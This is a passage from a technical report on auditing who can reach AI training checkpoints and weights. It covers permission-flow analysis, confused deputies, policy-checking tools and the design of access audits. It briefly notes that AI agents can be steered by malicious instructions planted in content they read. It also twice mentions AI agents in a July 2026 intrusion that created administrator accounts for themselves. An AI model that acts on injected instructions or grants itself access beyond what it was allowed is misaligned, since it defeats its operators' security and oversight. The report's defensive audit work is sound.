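1. She submits a job. The job contains code she chose and runs as J, so the flow from J to her turns on. She now has J's permission to take on C.
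2. Her code takes on C, which turns on the flow from C to J. The union rule carries the permission to write checkpoints from C to J, and from J to her.

Every researcher can make the same two moves. The access list had one holder, but the analysis shows that there are 402 (C, J and the 400 researchers). None of them needs to steal a password or exploit a software flaw.

Whether this counts as privilege escalation depends on what the lab intended, which the flow analysis can't determine. Training jobs have to save checkpoints, so J needs some way to write them. But the lab may never have meant to let a researcher overwrite another team's checkpoints. To prevent that, it could give each team its own service identity, role and folder. With 20 teams of 20, only 22 principals could then write to any one folder. The lab could instead let J add new checkpoints but not change existing ones. The flow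 analysis can measure the effect of either change.

The permissions in this chain also belong to different authorisation layers. Suppose the provider runs the cloud account and the checkpoint storage, and the lab has installed its own scheduler. The provider enforces the rule that lets J take on C and the rule that lets C write checkpoints, so it can read both. The scheduler controls who can submit jobs, and the provider can't see that permission.

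The provider can therefore prove that anyone who can run code as J can alter the checkpoints. It doesn't need the lab's word for this, because its own systems apply the two rules. But it can't tell who those people are or how many there are. Its records would show J taking on C many times a day, and perhaps a job name that the lab supplied.

With this partial result, the provider can ask the lab for a list of everyone who can run code as J, instead of a general account of who has access. The provider can also rule out some paths. If the rules gave J no way to reach C or the folder, directly or through other roles, the right to submit jobs as J would not by itself let anyone write checkpoints, whatever the scheduler contained.

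The lab's answer would still be incomplete if it came only from the scheduler, because that list of 400 names leaves out people who can run code as J without submitting a job. A researcher can do this if she can edit a code library that other people's jobs load. In the ByteDance case, the internal memo accused Tian Keyu of using this kind of access, interfering with training by changing code. An administrator of the machines can also run code as J by copying J's credential while a job is running.

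### Programs that act for someone else

In the example, researchers control all the code that runs as J. A person can sometimes use the permissions of a program that has more access than they do, even if they control only a small part of what it does. Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Hardy's company sold time on a shared computer. A compiler on that computer had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory contained the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

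The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler had deliberately been given permission to write in the directory. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and it used its own to carry out a request that should have depended on the user's. Security researchers now call any program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's preferred solution was to have a user hand over permission to write to a file along with the file's name, which a user without that permission could not do.

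A training cluster contains many possible deputies, which are services that use their own permissions to act for users. For example, a service might delete old checkpoints to free storage, and any researcher can send it the name of a folder to clean. If the service doesn't check whether the folder belongs to her team, she can delete anyone's checkpoints by typing a different name, even though her permissions show only that she may use the service.

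This is hard to represent in the flow model because the correct flow depends on how the deputy's code treats a request. An auditor who draws no flow from the service to its users will miss the attack. Drawing a full flow gives every user all of the service's permissions, which is wrong if the service checks folders properly. It is safer to draw the full flow first and then inspect the service's code, but that code usually belongs to the lab.

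AI agents are especially difficult deputies. A programmer can check the few kinds of request a conventional service accepts, but an agent acts on text, some of which may come from people with fewer permissions than the agent has. Cyera notes that an attacker may not need to steal a credential if he can put malicious instructions into content the agent will process. Anyone who can write to a document that a powerful agent reads might then reach some of the agent's permissions.

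The 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, is the usual example of a confused deputy in a cloud account. The attacker sent a request to a badly configured firewall, a program meant to filter traffic to the bank's websites. The firewall passed the request to an internal service that supplies credentials to programs on the same machine. The firewall was allowed to use that service, so the service returned credentials for the firewall's role, and the attacker received them. The breach exposed the records of more than 100 million customers.

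Accounts differ on what happened next. Hu and Khurshid use the breach to illustrate a chain of roles, in which the first role couldn't read the customer files but could take on a second role that could. In their model, the attacker made one move, using the first role's permission to turn on the flow from the second. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a single role with a wildcard that gave access to more than 700 storage buckets. The FBI's criminal complaint from July 2019 also describes one role, which the attacker used to list the bank's storage folders and copy from them. The two-role version may therefore be a simplification for teaching.

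The number of roles affects which check would have caught the problem. With a single role, a list of effective permissions would have shown that a firewall could read customer files, and someone might have asked why. That list would have looked harmless if there were two roles, and only an analysis of reachable permissions would have revealed the path to the files. In either case, an audit of the bank's staff accounts would have found nothing, because the permissions belonged to a program.

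### Limits on what analysis can decide

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no single method can determine, for every access-control system, whether a given principal could ever obtain a given permission.

An access matrix represents a system as a table with a row for each principal and a column for each thing it might act on. Each cell lists the principal's rights over that thing. The system also has commands that let a user add or delete rights, or create or remove rows and columns, if certain rights are already in certain cells. The question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it.

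The proof uses the table as a computer. New rows serve as memory, since commands can create them without limit. The rights in each row record what is stored there, and one special right marks where the computer is working. Each step of a calculation corresponds to a command. The commands are arranged so that the right in question appears only if the calculation finishes. A method that could always predict whether the right would appear could also predict whether any computer program would finish, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

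The result applies to methods that have to work for every possible set of commands, so an auditor may still be able to get a definite answer about a particular cluster. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that the question becomes decidable (some method always gets the right answer) if each command makes only one change to the table.

Other researchers soon found a model that was much faster to analyse, the take-grant system, which Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder studied in the 1970s. Its rules are fixed in advance. A principal with a "take" right over another can take any right the other has, and one with a "grant" right can pass on its own rights. Principals can also create new principals and give up rights they have.

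If everything in the system is able to act, whether a researcher can gain access to a file depends only on whether an unbroken chain of take and grant rights, pointing in either direction, links her to someone who already has access. A computer can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the system. The test assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates, so it is more useful for assessing the risk of collusion than the risk of theft by one person acting alone.

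Hu and Khurshid's model is fast because its entities and permissions form a fixed, finite set, and an entity never loses a permission during the analysis. The largest real configuration they tested had 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, which allows at most 709,326 entity-permission pairs. Each round of the union rule either adds at least one pair or ends the calculation, so the program can't run forever. In practice it took less than 40 seconds.

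The program relies on permissions only being added and on the set of pairs being finite. If permissions could also disappear, it might have to consider every combination of those pairs, and the number of combinations has more than 200,000 digits. The set must be finite because, as Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978, the general question stays undecidable even if commands can never remove anything, as long as they can keep creating new principals.

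Real clusters gain new principals all the time. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion made 22 administrator accounts for themselves. An auditor could probably handle this by adding one stand-in for each kind of account that someone can create, and assuming its creator controls it. That keeps the set of principals finite, but nobody seems to have tested it on a training cluster.

Permissions also shrink in practice, for three main reasons. The first is explicit denial, a rule that forbids an action. In Amazon's cloud, a denial overrides any rule that allows the action. An engineer who joins a group with a denial can end up with fewer permissions than before, which the union rule misses because it only adds permissions.

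Some permissions also depend on conditions, such as the time of day, the network a request comes from, or whether the user signed in with a hardware key. Such conditions are common. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 55% of organisations on Amazon's cloud had set up data perimeters, which restrict access to trusted accounts or networks. They most often did this with denials and conditions in their storage bucket policies.

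Permissions can also expire. OpenAI's AccessManager, for example, grants access for a limited time. Suppose a researcher may submit jobs only on Monday, and J may take on C only on Friday. A model that keeps expired permissions would combine the two and report a path, but the path is real only if a job she submits on Monday is still running on Friday. The auditor therefore has to know how long jobs can run as well as when each permission ends.

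Adding such details can make the analysis much slower. In Kazdagli and colleagues' model, an identity may take on only one role during an attack, and the program looks for the shortest attack rather than any attack. They show that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their program still found attacks in 14 real company configurations, so NP-hardness doesn't rule out useful results.

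An auditor could avoid much of this difficulty by running the simple analysis twice. The first run would ignore all denials, conditions and expiry dates. It would report some paths that don't work, but it wouldn't miss a working path because of those three features. The second run would assume that every denial applies, every condition fails and every temporary permission has expired, so it would report only paths that none of these could block. The auditor would then need to check individually each principal that only the first run found. This is an inference from how the models work rather than a published audit method.

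Suppose the lab in the earlier example blocks C from writing checkpoints unless the request comes from inside the training cluster. The first run lists 402 principals who can write to the folder, and the second lists none. The auditor then has to find out where the researchers' jobs run. They run inside the cluster, so all 400 researchers could still overwrite the checkpoints, although the condition would stop an outsider who had stolen C's credentials.

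## Finding escalation paths with full and partial disclosure

An analyst with a customer's whole access configuration can do a full-disclosure analysis, which security researchers call "whitebox". If the customer reveals only part of the configuration, the analyst does a partial-disclosure, or "greybox", analysis. Cloud providers have run full-disclosure checks on their own layers for years. Partial-disclosure analysis is newer, and a provider would need it for the parts of a training cluster that only the lab can read.

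### Turning a policy into logic

Amazon's tool Zelkova translates an access policy into a logical formula. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe each request by its principal p, its action a and its resource r. The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows. Amazon refuses every request by default, and a statement that denies access overrides one that allows it, so the formula has this form:

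(at least one allow statement matches) ∧ ¬(any deny statement matches)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In the paper's example, a university course keeps an exam and its answers in a folder called cs240. The policy lets everyone read the whole folder, but denies students the answers:

a = read ∧ r starts with "cs240/" ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")

This policy has an easily missed mistake. "Everyone" includes people outside the university, so a stranger can read the exam. To catch the mistake, an administrator writes a second policy that sets the limit of acceptable access, for example that only students and teaching assistants may read the folder. Zelkova then uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. The solver looks for a request that the first policy allows and the second doesn't, such as a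 stranger's request to read the exam. If it proves that no such request exists, the first policy lets in nobody outside the permitted set. The solver can prove this without trying every possible user.

Searching policy text for suspicious words is less reliable than checking policies with Zelkova. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue, both of which seem to accept messages only from one named source. But one of them checks the source only if the request includes one, so a request without a source passes and anyone can send messages to the queue. Zelkova catches this because its formula covers requests without a source.

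In 2018 Amazon ran Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and 99% of a sample of a million questions took less than 160 milliseconds each. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle, and an auditor would have to treat that result as unresolved.

Amazon's Block Public Access setting, which stops customers from accidentally making storage public, also uses Zelkova. Malik Bouchet and colleagues presented the method in 2020. D'Antoni (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control*, explains that the check extracts the accounts, networks and users that a policy trusts, then tests whether anyone else has access. Customers don't have to specify what the policy was supposed to do. But the check only detects public access, so it would not flag a policy that lets 400 named employees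 overwrite a checkpoint.

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but whether Amazon allows a request often depends on several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in one account that tries to read a bucket in another. Amazon allows the request because the bucket's policy trusts Ace's account as a whole and a policy in that account lets Ace read the bucket. A tool that checked each policy separately and required both to allow Ace would wrongly report that the request is denied, because the bucket's policy doesn't name Ace. The newer model avoids this error by following the permission from the account to the role.

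The researchers compared their model with Amazon's actual authorisation program on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two always agreed. A program they wrote from Amazon's public documentation missed two unusual cases, and Amazon changed the documentation as a result. The authorisation program is secret, so an outside auditor has to work from the documentation, but a provider can test its analysis against the program itself.

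Amazon already uses the model to audit itself. One of its security tools regularly lists every principal that its policies allow to reach certain highly sensitive data, such as payment and health records. A provider could list who can reach a lab's checkpoints in much the same way, although the lab would own the accounts and have its own view of who should be on the list.

### What Amazon offers its customers

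In June 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering customers a similar list (AWS, 2025). Its IAM Access Analyzer service already reported when outsiders could reach a customer's resources. It can now also report which users and roles inside the customer's organisation can reach resources the customer selects.

The customer switches this analysis on and pays for each resource monitored, and the findings appear on the customer's dashboard. According to AWS, an organisation's management account can start an analysis that covers all the organisation's accounts, while a member account can cover only its own users and roles. AWS suggests that compliance teams use the findings to meet audit requirements. An auditor who received the findings from the lab would still depend on it to choose the right resources and hand over all the results.

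AWS supports only six resource types for internal access analysis: two kinds of storage bucket, two kinds of database snapshot, and the tables and streams of its DynamoDB database. These do not include the machines that run training jobs, Kubernetes clusters, shared file systems or encryption keys. AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer* says that a customer can select a whole bucket but not a folder or file inside it. A lab that kept every team's checkpoints in one bucket could not analyze access to one team's folder separately.

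The report could also be empty for reasons unrelated to good security. The customer has to create a separate analyser in each AWS region, so one in Virginia would not check a bucket in Oregon. The service produces no internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles. If more than 3,000 principals can reach a resource, the service returns an error, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*. The error shows that access is very broad but doesn't provide the names an auditor would want. The analysis runs daily, so it could presumably miss a permission that lasts only a few hours.

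AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes the result as the "total effective permissions" of each principal. For the lab whose 400 researchers submit jobs as the service identity J, the report would include role C, which can write to the checkpoints. It would probably omit J, because J has to take on C before it can write to them, and it could not show the researchers if their permissions were in a scheduler outside Amazon's access system. In 2024, Kazdagli and colleagues similarly criticised Zelkova for analysing an organisation's current state and not the series of steps an attacker could take. An auditor could get further by asking who can take on C, then who can run code as J, but answering the second question would require information from outside the cloud account.

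Amazon has some of the tools it would need to start such an analysis itself. AWS's *create_service_linked_analyzer* documents a command that creates an analyser on a customer's behalf and that only authorised Amazon services can use. The command's format has fields for internal access, but the documentation lists only analysers that look for unused permissions as valid choices. The Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud also has an access analyser, which customers create themselves.

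### Searching for a series of steps

Model checking can find escalation paths that take several steps. Ilia Shevrin and Oded Margalit applied it to Amazon's access system in 2023. According to Hu and Khurshid, the method represents the configuration as a large set of true-or-false facts, such as "this user can take on this role", and each action an attacker could take changes some of them. The program then looks for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that gives the attacker a forbidden permission.

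This method can in principle represent actions that remove permissions, which the permission-flow model can't. But the number of possible states grows very quickly, and a search limited to ten steps can't rule out an attack that takes eleven. The researchers also had to write a logical description of each action by hand, and they concentrated on 21 known attack methods. Hu and Khurshid found that the result missed permission delegation altogether.

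Hu and Khurshid's tool, TAC, uses the permission-flow model and its 219 templates. They compared it with three free tools that also need full disclosure. PMapper traces which users and roles can sign in as which others. Pacu looks for 21 known attack patterns, and Cloudsplaining checks for a similarly limited set. Every test configuration contained at least one escalation path, and the table shows how often each tool missed it.

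| Tool, with full disclosure | 500 synthetic configurations | 31 public configurations | 2 real configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | Neither |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | Both |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | Both |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | Both |

The real configurations contained paths of five or more steps that combined several kinds of move. The older tools could not trace these paths, so a clean report from one of them would be weak evidence that a large company's account has no escalation paths.

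### Asking the customer questions

TAC also has a partial-disclosure version for customers who won't hand over their configuration. The customer chooses which users, roles and services to reveal, and the tool replaces their names with labels. The tool then generates yes-or-no questions about whether a particular entity has a particular permission. The customer can decline any question and sets a limit on the total number.

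Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a researcher can write to the checkpoint folder. The lab reveals three entities: the researcher (Entity 1), J (Entity 2) and C (Entity 3). With a template added for the scheduler, the tool could find the path with three questions:

1. Can Entity 1 submit jobs as Entity 2? The lab answers yes, so the tool records that Entity 2's permissions can flow to Entity 1.
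2. Can Entity 2 take on Entity 3? The lab answers yes. This permission flows to Entity 1, which can now use it to obtain Entity 3's permissions.
3. Can Entity 3 write to the folder? The lab answers yes, and the tool reports an escalation path from the researcher to the checkpoints.

If the lab declines the second question, the tool leaves that permission marked as unknown and looks for another route, for example by checking whether Entity 1 can take on Entity 3 directly. The refusal still uses up a question. The tool adds to its record of confirmed permissions only when the lab answers "yes", so a refusal and a "no" both leave the record unchanged. The tool doesn't treat a refusal as a sign that the lab has something to hide.

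There can be thousands of possible questions, so TAC first discards permissions that could neither open a flow between the revealed entities nor be the target themselves. A neural network then scores the remaining questions, using a map of the entities, the permissions and the answers so far, and TAC asks the highest-scoring one. The network learned by practising on 2,000 synthetic configurations, with a one-point penalty for every question to encourage it to find a path with few questions. Hu and Khurshid trained a separate network for each of 27 types of starting entity, since an attacker who controls a user account has different options from one who controls a program.

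On the 500 synthetic configurations that it hadn't practised on, TAC missed 57% of the paths with a limit of 10 questions and 27% with a limit of 100. With 100 questions, a version that hadn't practised at all missed 65%, and choosing questions at random missed more than 93%. When TAC found a path within the 100-question limit, it needed only 19 questions on average, so most of the paths it could find were fairly easy to find.

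TAC did better on the other tests. It found the path in all 31 public configurations with 20 questions, but these have only two or three entities each and 27 possible questions, so 20 questions cover most of them. More impressively, it found the paths in both real configurations within 60 questions, while the three older tools missed them even with full disclosure.

### How much the tests prove

Two real configurations are too few to estimate how often TAC would fail at other companies. Both came from an unnamed cloud security start-up, and the researchers could not publish the details. One of the researchers, Mohit Tiwari, listed an address at the security company Symmetry Systems in his earlier paper with Kazdagli, so he may have a commercial interest in such tools.

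OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini model wrote the synthetic configurations. It invented an organisation, gave its cloud account a security flaw based on documented attacks, and explained each step of the resulting escalation. The researchers then checked every explanation by hand, so the paths are probably genuine. But the model worked from Amazon's documentation and earlier studies of escalation, which the researchers had also used to write TAC's templates. An attack missing from those sources would probably be missing from both the tool and the test. TAC's perfect score therefore shows that it finds the kinds of path the researchers knew about.

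Hu and Khurshid argue that the tool's success on three independent test sets rules out this kind of overfitting. But the sets are not fully independent, because the AI model also received all 31 public configurations as source material. The partial-disclosure version had in effect been developed on cases similar to the public ones before it was tested on them.

The synthetic accounts also have far fewer connections between entities and permissions than the real ones (1,225 against 18,321), although they have a similar number of entities (137 on average against 204). Extra connections could give the tool more routes to find or more dead ends to explore, so it is hard to say whether they would improve or worsen its results.

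Every configuration tested had at least one escalation path, so the tests could not show whether TAC raises false alarms. Hu and Khurshid argue that it can't, because it reports a path only when it has established every step. That argument assumes the model represents each step correctly, but the union rule ignores denials, so TAC could report a path that a denial actually blocks.

A report that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a fraction q of all configurations contain a path, and the tool misses a fraction m of those. If it never raises false alarms, the chance that a configuration contains a path even though the tool found none is:

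qm / (qm + 1 − q)

With TAC's miss rate of 27% after 100 questions, the chance that a configuration contains a path when TAC finds none is 21% if half of all configurations contain one, and 71% if nine in ten do. Nine in ten may be closer to the truth, because large cloud accounts have so many unused permissions. Both results assume that the benchmark's miss rate applies elsewhere and that the customer is honest.

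### If the lab lies

Hu and Khurshid simulated the customer with a program that decided in advance, at random, which questions it would answer, and always answered those truthfully. A real lab with something to hide would refuse the questions that mattered, or leave J off the list of entities so that the tool could not ask about it. The simulation therefore doesn't measure how well the tool would do against a customer trying to defeat it.

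The lab could hide a path even more simply by lying. If it falsely answered "no" when asked whether J can take on C, the tool would search elsewhere and might find nothing. The record would then look the same as one from a lab with no such path. A false "yes" could make the tool report a path that doesn't exist, so positive findings also depend on the lab answering truthfully.

The partial-disclosure method protects the customer's secrets from the auditor, but the auditor has to rely on the customer to answer honestly. The method suits a lab that fears theft by its own staff and wants to find weak points without showing anyone its whole configuration. It is much less suitable for auditing the lab's leaders, because they could decide what the lab answers.

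A provider has an advantage over the outside security company Hu and Khurshid had in mind, because it can look up some of the answers itself, such as whether J can take on C. It could also mix in questions whose answers it already knows, to test the lab's honesty. But a careful liar would know which systems the provider can read and lie only about the others.

The provider could also reverse TAC's treatment of unknown permissions and assume that everyone has any permission it can't check. If no path to the checkpoints appears even then, the lab's answers about those permissions don't matter. This method is an inference from the permission-flow model, and it would work only if the provider knew about every entity that could form part of a path. It would often produce a long list of possible paths, but the provider could use them to decide what to ask the lab.

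### Which layers need questions

On a fully managed cluster, a provider could analyse the cloud account and object storage in full, except for the people behind each role or group. It could also fully analyse the virtual network that connects the machines. *Reachability analysis for AWS based networks* (Backes) presents Tiros, an Amazon tool that translates a network's configuration into logic, much as Zelkova does for policies. With suitable flow templates, the provider could also analyse the Kubernetes rules.

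The table gives examples of questions the provider would still have to ask. They are inferred from the providers' documentation and the tools above, since nobody seems to have run such an analysis on a lab's cluster.

| Layer on a fully managed cluster | What the provider could analyse | Example of a question for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | All policies, roles and denials | Which people can sign in under this role? |
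| Object storage | All bucket policies | Who holds the lab's own encryption keys? |
| Virtual network | All routes and firewall rules the provider manages | Do any of the lab's programs relay requests between networks? |
| Kubernetes | All roles and the groups or users they name | Who belongs to "platform-admins"? |
| Scheduler the lab installed | Only the service identities it uses elsewhere | Who can submit jobs as J? |
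| Shared file system | Who can attach or delete the whole volume | Which users can write to this folder? |
| Identity provider and in-house tools | Users and groups that the lab copies across | Who can add a member to a group or approve temporary access? |

The questions about group membership should come first, because a single group can grant rights in several layers. If the help-desk employee can add herself to "platform-admins", she may gain rights over machines, jobs and storage at once.

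On bare machines, the provider could still run TAC's partial-disclosure analysis, but it would have few records of its own to check the answers against.

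## Designing the audit

An access audit compares the access a cluster's systems allow with the lab's list of who should have it. The auditor may work for the provider or an outside body. The steps below combine permission analysis with the methods financial auditors use to check a company's lists. They are an inference rather than a published procedure.

### The steps

Suppose the lab with 400 researchers divides them into 20 teams of 20 and gives each team its own checkpoint folder. Its managers believe that a team can write only to its own folder. In fact every job still runs as the service identity J, and J can still take on C, a role that can write to all the folders. An audit of team 3's folder would go as follows:

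1. The auditor and the lab agree on the actions and resources to cover, such as overwriting a checkpoint, downloading finished weights or stopping another team's job. They include the right to change access rules, because anyone who has it can acquire the other rights. The lab then hands over a dated list of who should be able to do each thing. For writing to team 3's folder, it names 22 principals: the team's 20 members, J and C.
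2. The auditor extracts every principal and rule from the systems that enforce access, including the cloud account, Kubernetes, the storage service, the scheduler and the management network. The provider's own staff accounts belong in the extract too.
3. A program computes the reachable permissions, once ignoring all denials, conditions and expiry dates, and once assuming that all of them block access. There are none in this example, so both runs find the same 402 principals.
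4. The auditor compares the results with the lab's list. The 380 researchers on other teams appear in the results but not on the list.
5. The lab resolves each difference. It can remove the access, justify it and amend the list, or show that something the program missed blocks the path. All 380 differences here have the same cause, so the lab can remove them together by giving each team its own service identity and role.
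6. The auditor repeats the comparison whenever a change could alter the result.

An extract that covers only one region or project looks much like a full one, so gaps are easy to miss. The auditor could ask the provider to create a harmless account beforehand and then check that it appears in the extract. She could also compare the extract with the audit log. If an identity acted on the cluster last month but isn't in the extract, either someone has deleted it since or the extract is incomplete. This comparison might reveal short-lived accounts like those that OpenAI's agents created for themselves in July 2026, provided the log survived.

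The lab can also easily remove the differences by adding all 380 names to its list. The auditor should therefore keep the original list and report how many names the lab added after seeing the results, and who approved them.

The person who approved an entitlement may not understand it, particularly if an AI agent wrote the rule that grants it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work that depends on the research stops until they can. The proposal covers research, such as a change to a training recipe, but auditors could question the approver of an access rule in the same way.

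A new comparison should follow when people leave or change teams, when administrators edit rules, and when the cloud company rewrites a ready-made policy, which it may do without any action by the lab. The end of a migration should also trigger one, because the Beijing engineer who erased 89 terabytes of data used an account that should have lost its rights when his department moved to another cluster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that each audit conclusion state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

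The auditor also needs a record of every change to the permissions, so that a program can work out who had access at any given moment. This makes it possible to catch administrator rights that last only a short time, such as from noon to two.

### A standard for the lab's list

If the lab had listed all 402 principals, the comparison would have shown no problems, so the auditor also has to judge whether the list is reasonable. The five security levels RAND introduced in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* help with this. They range from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable states.

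*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the levels to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary company security and the need-to-know principle, which limits access to people whose work requires it. The third adds controls against malicious insiders. It also adds compartmentalisation, which separates information so that one compromised person or system exposes only part of it. The top two may require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years and need government support.

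Under the framework, the lab decides which insights to protect and against whom, so an auditor can't use it to work out who should have access. She can ask which level the lab claims and whether its access list fits that level. A lab that claims the third level, for example, would struggle to justify a folder that 20 separate teams can overwrite.

Each entry on the access list should give the action, the resource, the reason and the date the access ends, so that an auditor can judge whether the person needs it. She can check whether someone needs to write checkpoints for a particular run until March, but would struggle to check an entry that only grants "cluster access". Need-to-know applies to executives as well. A chief executive who never works on the cluster has little reason to hold a standing right to copy the weights.

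The standard works better for weights than for insights. Weights are in files, and each file has a set of principals who can read it. Insights are also in documents, messages and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can pass one on. An audit can establish who can read or change the training code, but many more people may know how it works.

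### Starting from the system

A completeness test finds people who have access but are missing from the lab's list. The auditor uses the system to identify everyone who can reach a folder, then checks that each person is on the list. Checking in the other direction, by confirming that the system gives each listed person the stated access, would find entries that are out of date, such as an engineer who left in June, but not people missing from the list. All 22 names listed for team 3's folder would pass, and the auditor would not learn about the other 380 researchers who can reach it.

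Financial auditors make the same distinction. A company can hide debts by leaving them out of its accounts, so an auditor won't find them by checking the debts it recorded. She has to start from other evidence, such as the company's later payments to suppliers. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the board that oversees audits of companies listed in the United States (the PCAOB), the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether a procedure tests for overstatement or, as in a search for undeclared permissions, understatement.

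The size of the sample matters too. Suppose the system contains 4,000 entitlements, one of which is undeclared. An auditor who draws 60 at random has a 1.5% chance (60/4,000) of finding it. If 40 are undeclared, the chance that the first draw misses them is 3,960/4,000, the chance that the second also misses is 3,959/3,999, and so on. Multiplying the 60 fractions gives a 54.5% chance of missing all 40, so the auditor has a 45.5% chance of finding at least one.

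| Entitlements drawn from the system | Chance of finding a single undeclared one | Chance of finding at least one of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.5% | 45.5% |
| 300 | 7.5% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 100% |

If all 60 sampled entitlements turn out to be declared, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 200 of the 4,000 are undeclared. If she samples from the lab's list instead of the system, she cannot find an undeclared entitlement, however large her sample is.

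The auditor should check all privileged access, meaning any right to copy or destroy weights, control other people's jobs or change permissions. Sampling suits financial accounts because a few small errors among thousands of invoices seldom make much difference to the totals, but a single undeclared administrator could delete every checkpoint. Privileged access seems to fit all three examples AS 1105 gives of situations where an auditor might examine every item: the items are few and high in value, other methods can't adequately address a significant risk, or software can test the whole population.

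Sampling is still useful for checks that a person has to make, such as calling employees to confirm that nobody else uses their accounts. The sample has to be random if the auditor wants to generalise from it. If she picks the 30 accounts that look most suspicious and finds that 10 are undeclared, she can't conclude that a third of all accounts are undeclared. AS 1105 rules out projecting results from hand-picked items to the whole population.

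### Lists that come through the lab

Checking every entry in an extract won't reveal entries that are missing. AS 1105 doesn't apply to access audits, but it addresses the same problem for information that the audited company produces. It requires the auditor to test whether the information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor must also judge whether the information is detailed enough for the audit.

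A newer paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and passed on to the auditor. It applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. An auditor should have the same concerns about a user list that a lab downloads from its cloud account and emails to her. She could avoid most of them by getting the file directly from the provider.

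Some of the information in the file may still come from the lab. If the lab's identity provider supplied the members of "platform-admins", the compute provider's export only repeats what the lab reported. AS 1105 also treats inquiries of company staff as insufficient evidence on their own, and that would include the yes-or-no answers a lab gives in a partial-disclosure analysis.

Companies that sell computing services already review access for their SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria for these reports in *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023). In a user-access review, managers go through a list of users and decide whether each still needs access. Veza, which sells software for these reviews, explains in *Completeness and Accuracy Procedures*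 that reviewers depend on an export from the system or on a separate governance tool, so their decisions are only as reliable as that data.

EY's *Identity and access management* calls access reviews the biggest challenge in managing access, and notes that companies often fail to update permissions when people leave or change roles. The audit firm Schellman advises companies to keep a record of the date they extracted the access list, the date of the review, the reviewers' names and the approvals. An access audit of a cluster should keep at least the same records.

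But a reviewer doing a conventional review could approve team 3's folder without noticing the 380 other researchers, because the folder's access list contains only C, which needs to be there.

SOC 2 reports on providers often assume that customers give the provider a complete and accurate list of authorised users, according to *Complementary User Entity Controls in SOC 2 Reports*, an article on the responsibilities these reports assign to customers. The accountant can then find the provider's controls satisfactory without testing any customer's list. This leaves the lab, as the customer, to verify who holds access, which is what an access audit is meant to establish.

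### Four designs

The provider could scan the lab's permissions continuously, recomputing who can reach each resource whenever a rule changes. This would cost little to run once the provider had built the software, and Amazon already does something similar for its own sensitive data. On a fully managed cluster, the scan would cover every rule the provider enforces, but it wouldn't identify the researchers behind J if the lab ran its own scheduler. The lab would reveal nothing new, but the provider would have a map of the shortest routes to the weights, which would be very useful to an attacker.

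In a joint reconciliation, the provider and the lab each extract their records and match them. The lab can supply the lists of group members and scheduler users that the provider lacks, so this design can cover every layer. It takes a lot of the lab's time because an engineer has to investigate each difference. To protect its staff's identities, the lab could replace names with codes, as long as each person had the same code in every system. The provider would have to trust that each code stood for one person and that the lab hadn't left anyone out.

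An outside auditor could instead compare the provider's extract with the lab's list, so that neither company would control the result. She would cover the same layers as the provider's scan unless the lab gave her more, and would have to test whether the extract was complete. Her fees would probably make this the most expensive design.

Using an outside auditor would also give a third organisation the map of routes to the weights. Attackers target auditors too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

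The fourth design is a live test, in which the auditor tries to use an identity that should be refused. To test team 3's folder, she could submit a job under the account of a researcher on team 7. The job would try to take on C and overwrite a dummy file with the same permissions as the real checkpoints. If it succeeded, the auditor would have direct proof of the path. She should also run the job from an account on team 3, which ought to succeed, because otherwise a refusal in the first run might only mean that the network was down.

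Live tests can settle cases that analysis leaves open, especially when a path appears only in the run that ignores denials and conditions. They also don't depend on a correct model of the permissions. But each test covers only one identity and one route, so a refusal doesn't rule out other routes, and the auditor can't test every sequence of moves for 400 people.

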